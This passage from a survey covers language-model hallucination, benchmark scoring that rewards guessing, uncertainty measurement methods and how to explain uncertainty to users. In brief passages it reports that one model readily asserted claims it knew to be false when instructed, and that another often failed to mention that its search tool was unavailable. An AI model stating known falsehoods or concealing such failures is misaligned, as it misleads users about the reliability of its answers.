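The theorem assumes training text without errors. Real text contains many errors, which models can repeat, so actual error rates may be higher than the bound. But the bound applies only to models that are calibrated in the sense above. Models typically are after the first stage of training, though later training can change that. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

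Shao disagrees and calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable." Flaws in the training data, the training process and the final checks can coincide and let a falsehood through, and Shao expects the problem to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. The possibility of coinciding flaws is a good reason to expect some errors from any real system. The argument about next-token prediction is weaker, because the 2025 proof applies to any method that fits a model to the statistics of text.

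OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true in principle, but in practice a model must be able to tell which questions it would get wrong, and the theorem doesn't show how well any model can do that.

The theory also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations. Language models have often invented academic references, even though most papers appear in many places, such as journals, indexes and their authors' websites. Few are one-time facts, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title. The problem varies by subject. Shao cites a 2025 study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when the questions concerned science with a broad, established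 consensus.

### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the way developers grade their models keeps later training from reducing false statements as much as it could. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

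Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under this grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstention earns none, so guessing always pays. If the benchmark instead deducted three points for an error, the same guess would earn

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points

on average, and the model would do better to abstain. In general, if an error costs *L* points, a guess is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. Right-or-wrong grading also favors specific answers. "September 30" might earn a point, while "sometime in autumn" would not, even if it were true.

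Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little. This scoring can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

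The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and compared the answers, and the system abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows approximate results for four leading models of the time.

| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
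| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds, and most users would probably welcome that. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a company that adopted it would drop in any ranking based on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each benchmark question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With a penalty of one point, the check improved every model's score. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

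### Is grading really to blame?

The experiment shows which behavior the benchmarks reward, but not whether those rewards caused the hallucinations. Testing that would require training similar models under different grading rules and comparing them. The researchers infer the link because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but a company might prefer a model that guesses even if no leaderboard existed, because many people would find a chatbot that declined half of their questions annoying.

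Benchmarks for hallucination already exist but have not solved the problem. Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboards rarely include them, so a model that does well on one can still score poorly on the many tests that reward guessing. They concede that their own proposal has a weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that correctly abstains when the instructions mention a three-point penalty may still guess when a patient asks about a drug dose. Someone has to decide how cautious the model should be by default, and the right level is different for a pub quiz than for a hospital.

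### What happens inside a model when it answers or abstains

Grading may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but it doesn't explain how a model arrives at a guess. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of ten small open models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), each with 3 to 14 billion internal numbers. The researchers gave the models both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

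Before a language model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. One study took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin a reply like "I don't know." When this difference, called the margin, is positive, the model leans toward answering. The margin's sign matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin about 81% of the time on average, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

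To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of a model's components and trained the dials to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the dials up, and separately down, and noted which ones stayed put. The components with those dials made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later layers. Even when a model abstained, its internal balance moved steadily toward answering through the first 80% of its layers and shifted back only after that. When a model gave an unsupported answer, this late shift was too small to make it abstain.

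Amplifying the abstention components by up to a factor of three reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also increased needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program trained on the components' activity worked better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins did, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. Other methods for detecting hallucinations also use a model's internal activity.

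The labels "answering" and "abstention" are a simplification. Removing the components that promote answering made the models abstain less often, because those components also help to tell the two kinds of question apart. The study also covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The question of Adam Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer that the model lacks. The results also don't show whether right-or-wrong grading produced the pattern, or whether the largest commercial models share it.

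### How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates depend heavily on which questions the testers choose and what they count. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%, even though it answered only 20% of the questions wrong.

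When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers correct, and a version of Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. A model can answer many questions correctly and still be poor at abstaining. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so the newest results aren't comparable with earlier ones.

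Some recent models often decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the section on false statements in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of deliberately obscure questions in 12 languages, the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them.

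OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because earlier models had already failed in these conversations, and a different model would probably avoid some of those mistakes even if it were no more reliable overall.

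Some confident falsehoods come from following instructions rather than from hallucination. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. To a user, such a claim would look like a hallucination, but better factual knowledge would not prevent it.

### What web search changes

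In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. None of them searched the web, and all three invented a title and gave the wrong year. Two also named the wrong university. A search would probably have found the right answer, because dissertations are public documents. The researchers cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

When a search finds nothing, as with an unlisted birthday, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count the letters in a word, and it can bring in new errors. According to Shao, in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, cited as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers.

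A search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. It then counted how often the final answer didn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Someone reading one of those answers could easily have assumed that it was based on current sources.

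### Invented cases in court

One of the first well-documented harms occurred in court. In 2023, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a language model had invented. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* recounts that they had believed the cases were real. Shao cites later filings with the same problem. A model may produce a plausible case name because a lawyer has asked for a precedent that doesn't exist. Facts that appear only once in the training data may not be the main cause, since court decisions, like academic papers, usually appear in several places.

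A lawyer can easily check an invented citation by looking up the case before filing. Other hallucinations give people less reason to check. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about the airline's bereavement fares, which led to the legal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The customer was asking the airline about its own rules, and most people would treat its answer as authoritative.

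## Can a system tell why it is uncertain?

Air Canada's customer saw nothing to suggest that the chatbot might be wrong. Uncertainty quantification methods could provide a warning by estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. For language models, most of these methods produce a single number. That number is often informative when a question has one right answer that the model may not know, but it is much less reliable when the question is unclear or has several right answers. It also doesn't show which of these situations applies.

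### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The method that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. If an answer has three words with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. Long answers tend to score low this way, so developers often take an average per word, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 71%. Either figure can be low just because there are many ways to phrase the same fact.

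Another method is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling turned on, and see how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. This is easy for a date or a multiple-choice option, but two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing many words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers by meaning:

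1. The system samples several answers, usually ten.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The system computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. It is zero when all the answers are in one group.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09, but all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. The model is then asked ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it answers "KRAS G12C" (correct) six times and "KRAS G12D" four times. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 by either method. A system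 that counted wordings would therefore treat the answer about Paris as less reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They used the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect method) to measure how well the scores separated wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the system treated the answers as conflicting.

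The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and needs only one extra line in the prompt, but the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), a position paper, argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, and so miss errors that the model makes every time. The criticism applies to semantic entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. But their results show that such errors are common enough for inconsistency to be a useful warning sign.

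### How well calibrated is stated confidence?

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, particularly on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most released in 2024 or 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on some easy tests, a pattern psychologists have also found in people.

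To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. They calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Over all the life expectancy questions, models designed to reason step by step judged their own accuracy much better than ordinary chat models did. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their true probability of being right was 54.2%, while the figures for chat models were 66.5% and 52.8%.

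ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and honestly stated 25% every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the honest guesser. Newer models weren't always better, and the worst score, 0.367, belonged to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent in the test. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

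Agreement between a model's answers may be a better guide to whether they are correct than the confidence the model states. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 200 factual questions that people had typed into Google. The average gap between GPT-4o's stated confidence and its accuracy was 45.5 percentage points. The gap was 14 points when the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of ten answers that agreed.

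A badly calibrated score can still put answers in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It did better on the conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, resolving 4 of 17, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. The setup probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because selecting problems with high estimates also selects for inflated estimates. Nine successes are also too few to measure the quality of the ranking precisely.

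### Three causes behind one number

Prabhudesai and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a chatbot's answers into three types:

- **Outcome variability** means that the answer varies in the real world, like the time it takes to drive across Manhattan.
- **Model uncertainty** means that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.
- **Prompt ambiguity** means that the question has more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, a car's fuel economy depends on whether the user means city or highway driving.

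The first two correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Prompt ambiguity is a third cause, and better data or a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily remove it. A single question can involve all three. For example, someone might ask about a train from New York to London, then explain that they meant a plane. The model may still not know the flight times, and the actual time will depend on wind and airport delays.

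In 2024, the researchers tested whether they could recognize each cause from the output of GPT-3.5, already an old model. For prompt ambiguity, they asked about an SUV's cargo space without saying whether the rear seats were up or down. For model uncertainty, they asked about the cargo space of a fictional vehicle, and for outcome variability, the delivery time between two places. They also asked about the length of a well-known vehicle, a question with little uncertainty of any kind.

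The probability of the number in the model's answer was often poorly calibrated, and even a calibrated probability couldn't have shown which of the three causes made the model uncertain. For example, the model could give its top answer a probability of 20% in all three cases. The remaining 80% might be concentrated around a very different number because the question has two interpretations, scattered widely because the model lacks the relevant information, or spread over nearby numbers because delivery times vary.

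The five most probable answers were more informative. The ambiguous question produced two peaks about half the time, the question about the fictional vehicle produced low and roughly equal probabilities, and delivery times formed a rough bell shape around the expected range. Sampling 25 separate answers at a higher temperature gave similar patterns, with two peaks appearing more consistently for ambiguous questions. Asking for 25 guesses in a single reply didn't separate the causes of uncertainty well. The researchers described results for a few vehicle and driving scenarios but did not measure how often someone could identify the right cause from the shape alone.

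A later paper, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), proves that the shape of the answer distribution is not enough, in general, to tell why a model is uncertain. It uses questions such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Suppose a model answers "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% of the time. Both answers are right, so the variation is harmless. If the question were which sister has ice powers, the same split would mean that the model was wrong a third of the time. No formula that uses only the answers' probabilities can distinguish these cases, because the probabilities are identical.

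Tomov and colleagues then tested how well existing methods rank questions by how much knowledge the model lacks. With one Gemma model, semantic entropy ranked pairs of questions correctly 91% of the time when each question had one right answer, but only 55% of the time on a set of questions with several right answers. However, their definition of knowledge is demanding because it requires the model to match a "true" distribution of answers, which they estimated from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. A model that always answered "Elsa" would count as badly mistaken even though that answer is correct.

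### When a question has several answers, or none

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by accepting any right answer. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several right answers, and one is missing information needed to answer it. Their instructions for rewriting questions include an example of the third kind, in which a question about the first soccer club to win three European tournaments calls them "all three of those tournaments" instead of naming them. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

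The researchers tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models: two Llama models, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4.1. For the ambiguous questions, they counted a request for clarification as right and any direct answer as wrong.

They scored the methods with the prediction-rejection ratio. Imagine that a system throws out its answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, until it has discarded 75% of them. If the uncertainty scores are good, the wrong answers go first and the average quality of the remaining answers rises quickly. Plotting this quality against the share of answers discarded gives a curve, and the ratio compares the areas under three such curves:

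ratio = (method − random) / (perfect − random)

Here "random" means discarding answers in random order, and "perfect" means discarding every wrong answer first. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the averages for four of the methods. Semantic density combines the probabilities of sampled answers with how close those answers are in meaning to the model's main answer.

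| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods had lower averages once the questions included ambiguity or several right answers, but for opposite reasons.

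A model looks too uncertain when a question has several right answers. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and the model gives five suitable animals a probability of 20% each, "camel" looks like a poor guess even though it is correct. If they repeat the question, the model's answers also vary, although none of them is wrong.

Ambiguous questions make a model look too certain. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered as if it were the only one, so their answers were often probable and consistent. Their uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for clear questions that they got wrong. A system that discarded its most uncertain answers might therefore remove wrong answers to clear questions but keep confident answers based on the wrong interpretation of an ambiguous one.

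Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. These rates probably understate what the models could do, because the prompt instructed them to answer in one sentence and "provide only the answer." The study also excluded reasoning models, which may be better at noticing that something is missing.

The averages hide large differences between models. When questions had several right answers, the ratio for semantic entropy rose slightly for the smaller Llama model, from 0.611 to 0.640, but fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for the larger one. Stated confidence worked very well for GPT-4.1 on questions with one right answer, with a ratio of 0.855, but the ratio dropped to about 0.30 with either complication. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong, so the 0.855 depends on how the method ranked those few errors.

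### Diagnosing the cause from disagreement

The proof by Tomov and colleagues applies to methods that use only probabilities. A system can also use the question and the explanations in the answers, and Nan and colleagues tried to make use of this additional information.

Their system runs the same question through a model ten times and computes the entropy of the answers. If the entropy is high, a second model takes the question and all ten answers and classifies the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. For example, when the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. These answers contain the same facts and differ because "in 1920" doesn't specify a date. When answers disagreed about the energy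 changes in a flashlight, some relied on the false assumption that a battery stores electrical energy instead of chemical energy. The second model identified this as the missing knowledge.

The researchers had no list of correct diagnoses, so they checked the diagnoses indirectly. If a question really is ambiguous, clarifying it should make the answers agree more. For a Llama model on one set of questions, clarification reduced the entropy by 37% when the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28% when it was both and 24% when it was missing knowledge. The reductions are in the expected order, but the differences are modest. For GPT-3.5 on a set of science questions, the reductions were 28%, 24% and 24%. Clarification may help in every case because it gives the model more information. *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its mathematical model of prompts and responses,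 uncertainty falls as the prompt includes more relevant information.

A system can also diagnose itself this way, at least roughly. When the Llama model analyzed its own answers to the first set of questions, the reductions were in the same order, at 28%, 23% and 21%.

The researchers also tested whether supplying the missing knowledge helped. They searched the web for the concept that the second model had identified and added a short passage about it to the question. On physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. The comparison was with no passage at all, so any relevant background passage might have produced some of the improvement. Even with a passage, the models got 23 questions wrong in a sample of 20 physics and 20 chemistry questions, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation.

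The biggest weakness is that the diagnosis starts only when the answers disagree. If a model picks the same interpretation of an ambiguous question all ten times, as the models in Goloburda and colleagues' study often did, the system never looks for ambiguity. Some other methods avoid this by changing the question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified or slightly altered versions of a question and measure how much the answers vary. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents a method that also identifies which part of the question is ambiguous. It separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the methods the paper compared it with. The extra versions take time and computation, as do Nan and colleagues' ten answers and two rounds of analysis.

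### Are two kinds of uncertainty enough?

Researchers who try to identify the cause of uncertainty usually start by distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that this distinction is too limited for chatbots, partly because researchers don't agree on what the terms mean.

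Their main example is like a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. Someone who knows this but hasn't seen the coin has narrowed its possible biases to two candidates. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to its minimum if it depends on how many candidates remain, but at its maximum if it depends on how much they disagree, because one always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails. Other researchers define it by how similar a case is to the training data, which would give another answer.

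Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If developers fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they were measuring nearly the same thing.

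Conversation makes the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even less clear. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. If the chatbot has to answer immediately, the uncertainty seems aleatoric, because more training wouldn't tell it which country the user means. If it can ask, the uncertainty looks epistemic, because one short question removes it. Any uncertainty left once it stops asking seems aleatoric again. The label therefore depends on what the system can find out and tries to find out, as well as on the question and the model.

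The two terms are still useful, even though they don't name fixed properties of an answer. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms communicate a rough idea and can help developers decide which training data to collect, but they ask researchers to state exactly what they mean. In practice, the distinction is about what would reduce the uncertainty. More data might help a model that lacks knowledge, and a follow-up question might resolve an ambiguity, but neither will make traffic predictable.

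The distinction is clearest when the task is fixed and someone knows the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly. In one example, a memo describes a research paper whose true chance of acceptance is 86%. This lets the researchers separate the part of a model's error that no model could avoid from the part that better estimates would remove. Real data rarely allow this because each case has only one outcome, and a single acceptance doesn't reveal whether the chance was 86% or 60%.

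Developers often don't need to separate the kinds of uncertainty exactly. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a system that checks whether an input is too far from the training data and whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Either check can make the classifier abstain, so nobody has to decide which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

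## What should users be told about each cause?

A classifier can abstain without identifying the cause of its uncertainty, but a person who has to act on an answer usually needs to know more. A general warning that AI makes mistakes adds little, because most people already believe it but can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. In a survey of about 1,500 people, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said it never does.

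An uncertainty explanation states why a system is uncertain, rather than why it gave its answer. For example, a skin app might call a mole suspicious because its border is irregular, but be uncertain because the photo is blurred. Users who are told about the blur know to take another photo.

### What users ask

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM about what users of their AI products want to know. The resulting question bank has more than 50 questions in nine groups, according to Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022). Six groups concern how the model behaves: how it works overall, why it gave an output, why it didn't give a different one, what would change the output, what would leave it the same, and what would happen if the input changed. The other three concern the system's performance, its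 training data and the use of its output.

The designers often ranked "why" questions highest and performance questions lowest. Many hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users might misread them, and because accuracy on test data can differ from what users experience. Some doubted that a small difference in accuracy would change what anyone did. They also dismissed confidence scores as hard to act on.

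Users may still care about errors. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want explained, found a single performance figure too general. One person considering a self-driving car wanted results for different road and weather conditions, to know how often they could be confident in the car on rainy days.

The question bank came from designers at one company, so it is only indirect evidence about users, but later studies asked users directly. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a system that would predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant asked about the demographics and medical conditions of the patients in the training data because she wanted to know when to rely on her own experience rather than the system.

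For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each person had to decide whether an organization should adopt a health wristband for older people or a program that predicts employment. Those who saw high risks asked why anyone wanted to use the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) added questions about who had made a system and how updates had changed it.

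### Matching information to causes

For each cause, the table lists the question it raises for users, the information that would answer that question, and the action the information supports.

| Cause | The user's question | Information that answers it | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | How often is the system wrong in cases like mine? | Error rates in similar cases | Decide whether the risk is acceptable or get a second opinion |
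| Data gaps | Does the system have experience with cases like mine? | Who and what the data covered, and when they end | Rely less on the output if the case falls outside the data |
| Opacity | How can I tell whether this answer is right? | Evidence that someone can check without the system | Check the evidence or ask an expert to |
| Nondeterminism | Would I get the same answer again? | Whether the answer holds on repetition | Treat an answer that changes as unsettled |
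| Hallucination | Which of these statements can I rely on? | A source for each claim, or a note that there is none | Check the claims that matter and set aside unsupported ones |
| Ambiguous request | Did the system understand what I meant? | A clarifying question | Supply the missing detail |

Research best supports the first two rows. For questions about performance, the 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues recommends providing performance figures, the uncertainty of each prediction and a description of the model's strengths and limitations. For questions about data, it recommends providing the source, size, population coverage and possible biases. The focus on similar cases comes from the participants in *EUCA*, and the action for data gaps comes from the clinician who wanted to know when to trust her own experience.

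The opacity row partly departs from the guide, which recommends answering "why" questions with influential features, rules or similar examples. Even a faithful explanation of this kind doesn't show that the AI's answer is right. One designer described something closer to independent evidence to Liao and colleagues. The designer's team had built a clinical tool that imitated how doctors look for evidence, by showing them statements from published papers about patients like theirs.

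For hallucination, *U-Lens* (2026) points out that a long answer can contain uncertain claims, vague statements and unsupported details in different places, and one score for the whole answer can't show where they are. The advice to give a source for each claim is an inference from this. The rows on nondeterminism and ambiguity, and most of the last column, are also inferences, from the experiments with repeated and unclear questions. None of these studies tests the six rows together.

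### One medical question, six messages

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?" Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and together they can harm the kidneys, especially in older people. The chatbot can see Ruth's age but not her prescriptions, and it is about to answer that a few days' use is fine. The messages below use made-up figures to show what Ruth might see for each cause.

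| Cause | Message |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Which blood pressure medicine do you take? Do you also take a water pill?" |
| Statistical error | "In our tests, the chatbot said 60 times that a painkiller was safe with a blood pressure medicine. Pharmacists disagreed 12 times." |
| Data gaps | "Our tests included very few people over 80. The chatbot's drug information ends in March 2026." |
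| Opacity | "You can check this answer in the leaflet that came with your ibuprofen. Look for the section on other medicines." |
| Nondeterminism | "We ran your question ten times. Seven answers said yes and three said no." |
| Hallucination | "Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective: stated in the leaflet. A few days' use is safe at any age: no source found." |

The clarifying question should come first because the other messages depend on the answer. If the conversation doesn't specify which medicine Ruth takes, ten runs might give different answers only because they were based on different medicines. They might also give the same answer because they were all based on the same wrong one.

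The message about statistical error covers only the cases where the chatbot said a combination was safe. Suppose the tests also included 140 warnings, all correct. The chatbot would then have been right 94% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time when it said a combination was safe. Ruth is about to get that kind of answer, so the lower figure applies to her. The message uses counts instead of percentages because *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a study in which showing uncertainty as frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on a model and made them less prone to favor what they already believed.

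The message about data describes the tests because developers know whom they included in their own tests, but few could say how much of a language model's training text concerns people over 80.

The last two messages could easily mislead. Even if all ten runs had said yes, the chatbot should not describe its answer as "confirmed." A source is useful only if it supports the claim, so the chatbot should show the relevant passage as well as a link. The missing source matters here because the unsupported claim is the one that would lead Ruth to take the ibuprofen.

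A pharmacist who reads the same answer needs different details, such as the doses and patients' kidney function in the relevant studies. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, makes a similar distinction for medical AI. A surgeon may want to know whether uncertainty comes from too little data on some kinds of patient, a flaw in the image, or the model itself. Fan wants explanations for patients to be understandable and reassuring, without causing unnecessary alarm. But an explanation for Ruth shouldn't leave out the 12 mistakes to reassure her.

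### Before use, with the answer or on request

Showing Ruth all six messages at once would probably be a mistake. Zhang and Hußmann cite an experiment in which making a model more transparent made it harder for people to notice its serious mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in. Developers can reduce this overload by spreading the information over time.

Some of this information is available before anyone uses the system. A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and how well it performed, ideally for different groups of people. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how people collected it and whom it covers. These documents are most useful to the organizations that choose a system. A hospital could compare its patients with those described in a sepsis model's datasheet before buying the model,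 but few patients would read the datasheet.

Users can get a shorter version when they first open the product. Designers told Liao and colleagues in interviews that users tend to ask about data and output then, and usually ask "why" after a surprising result. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for designers, gives the example of an app that identifies plants. The app could tell new users that 75% of its training examples were plants native to North America and 25% came from South America. This might make a hiker in Peru more careful, but the app's error rate for South American plants would be more useful.

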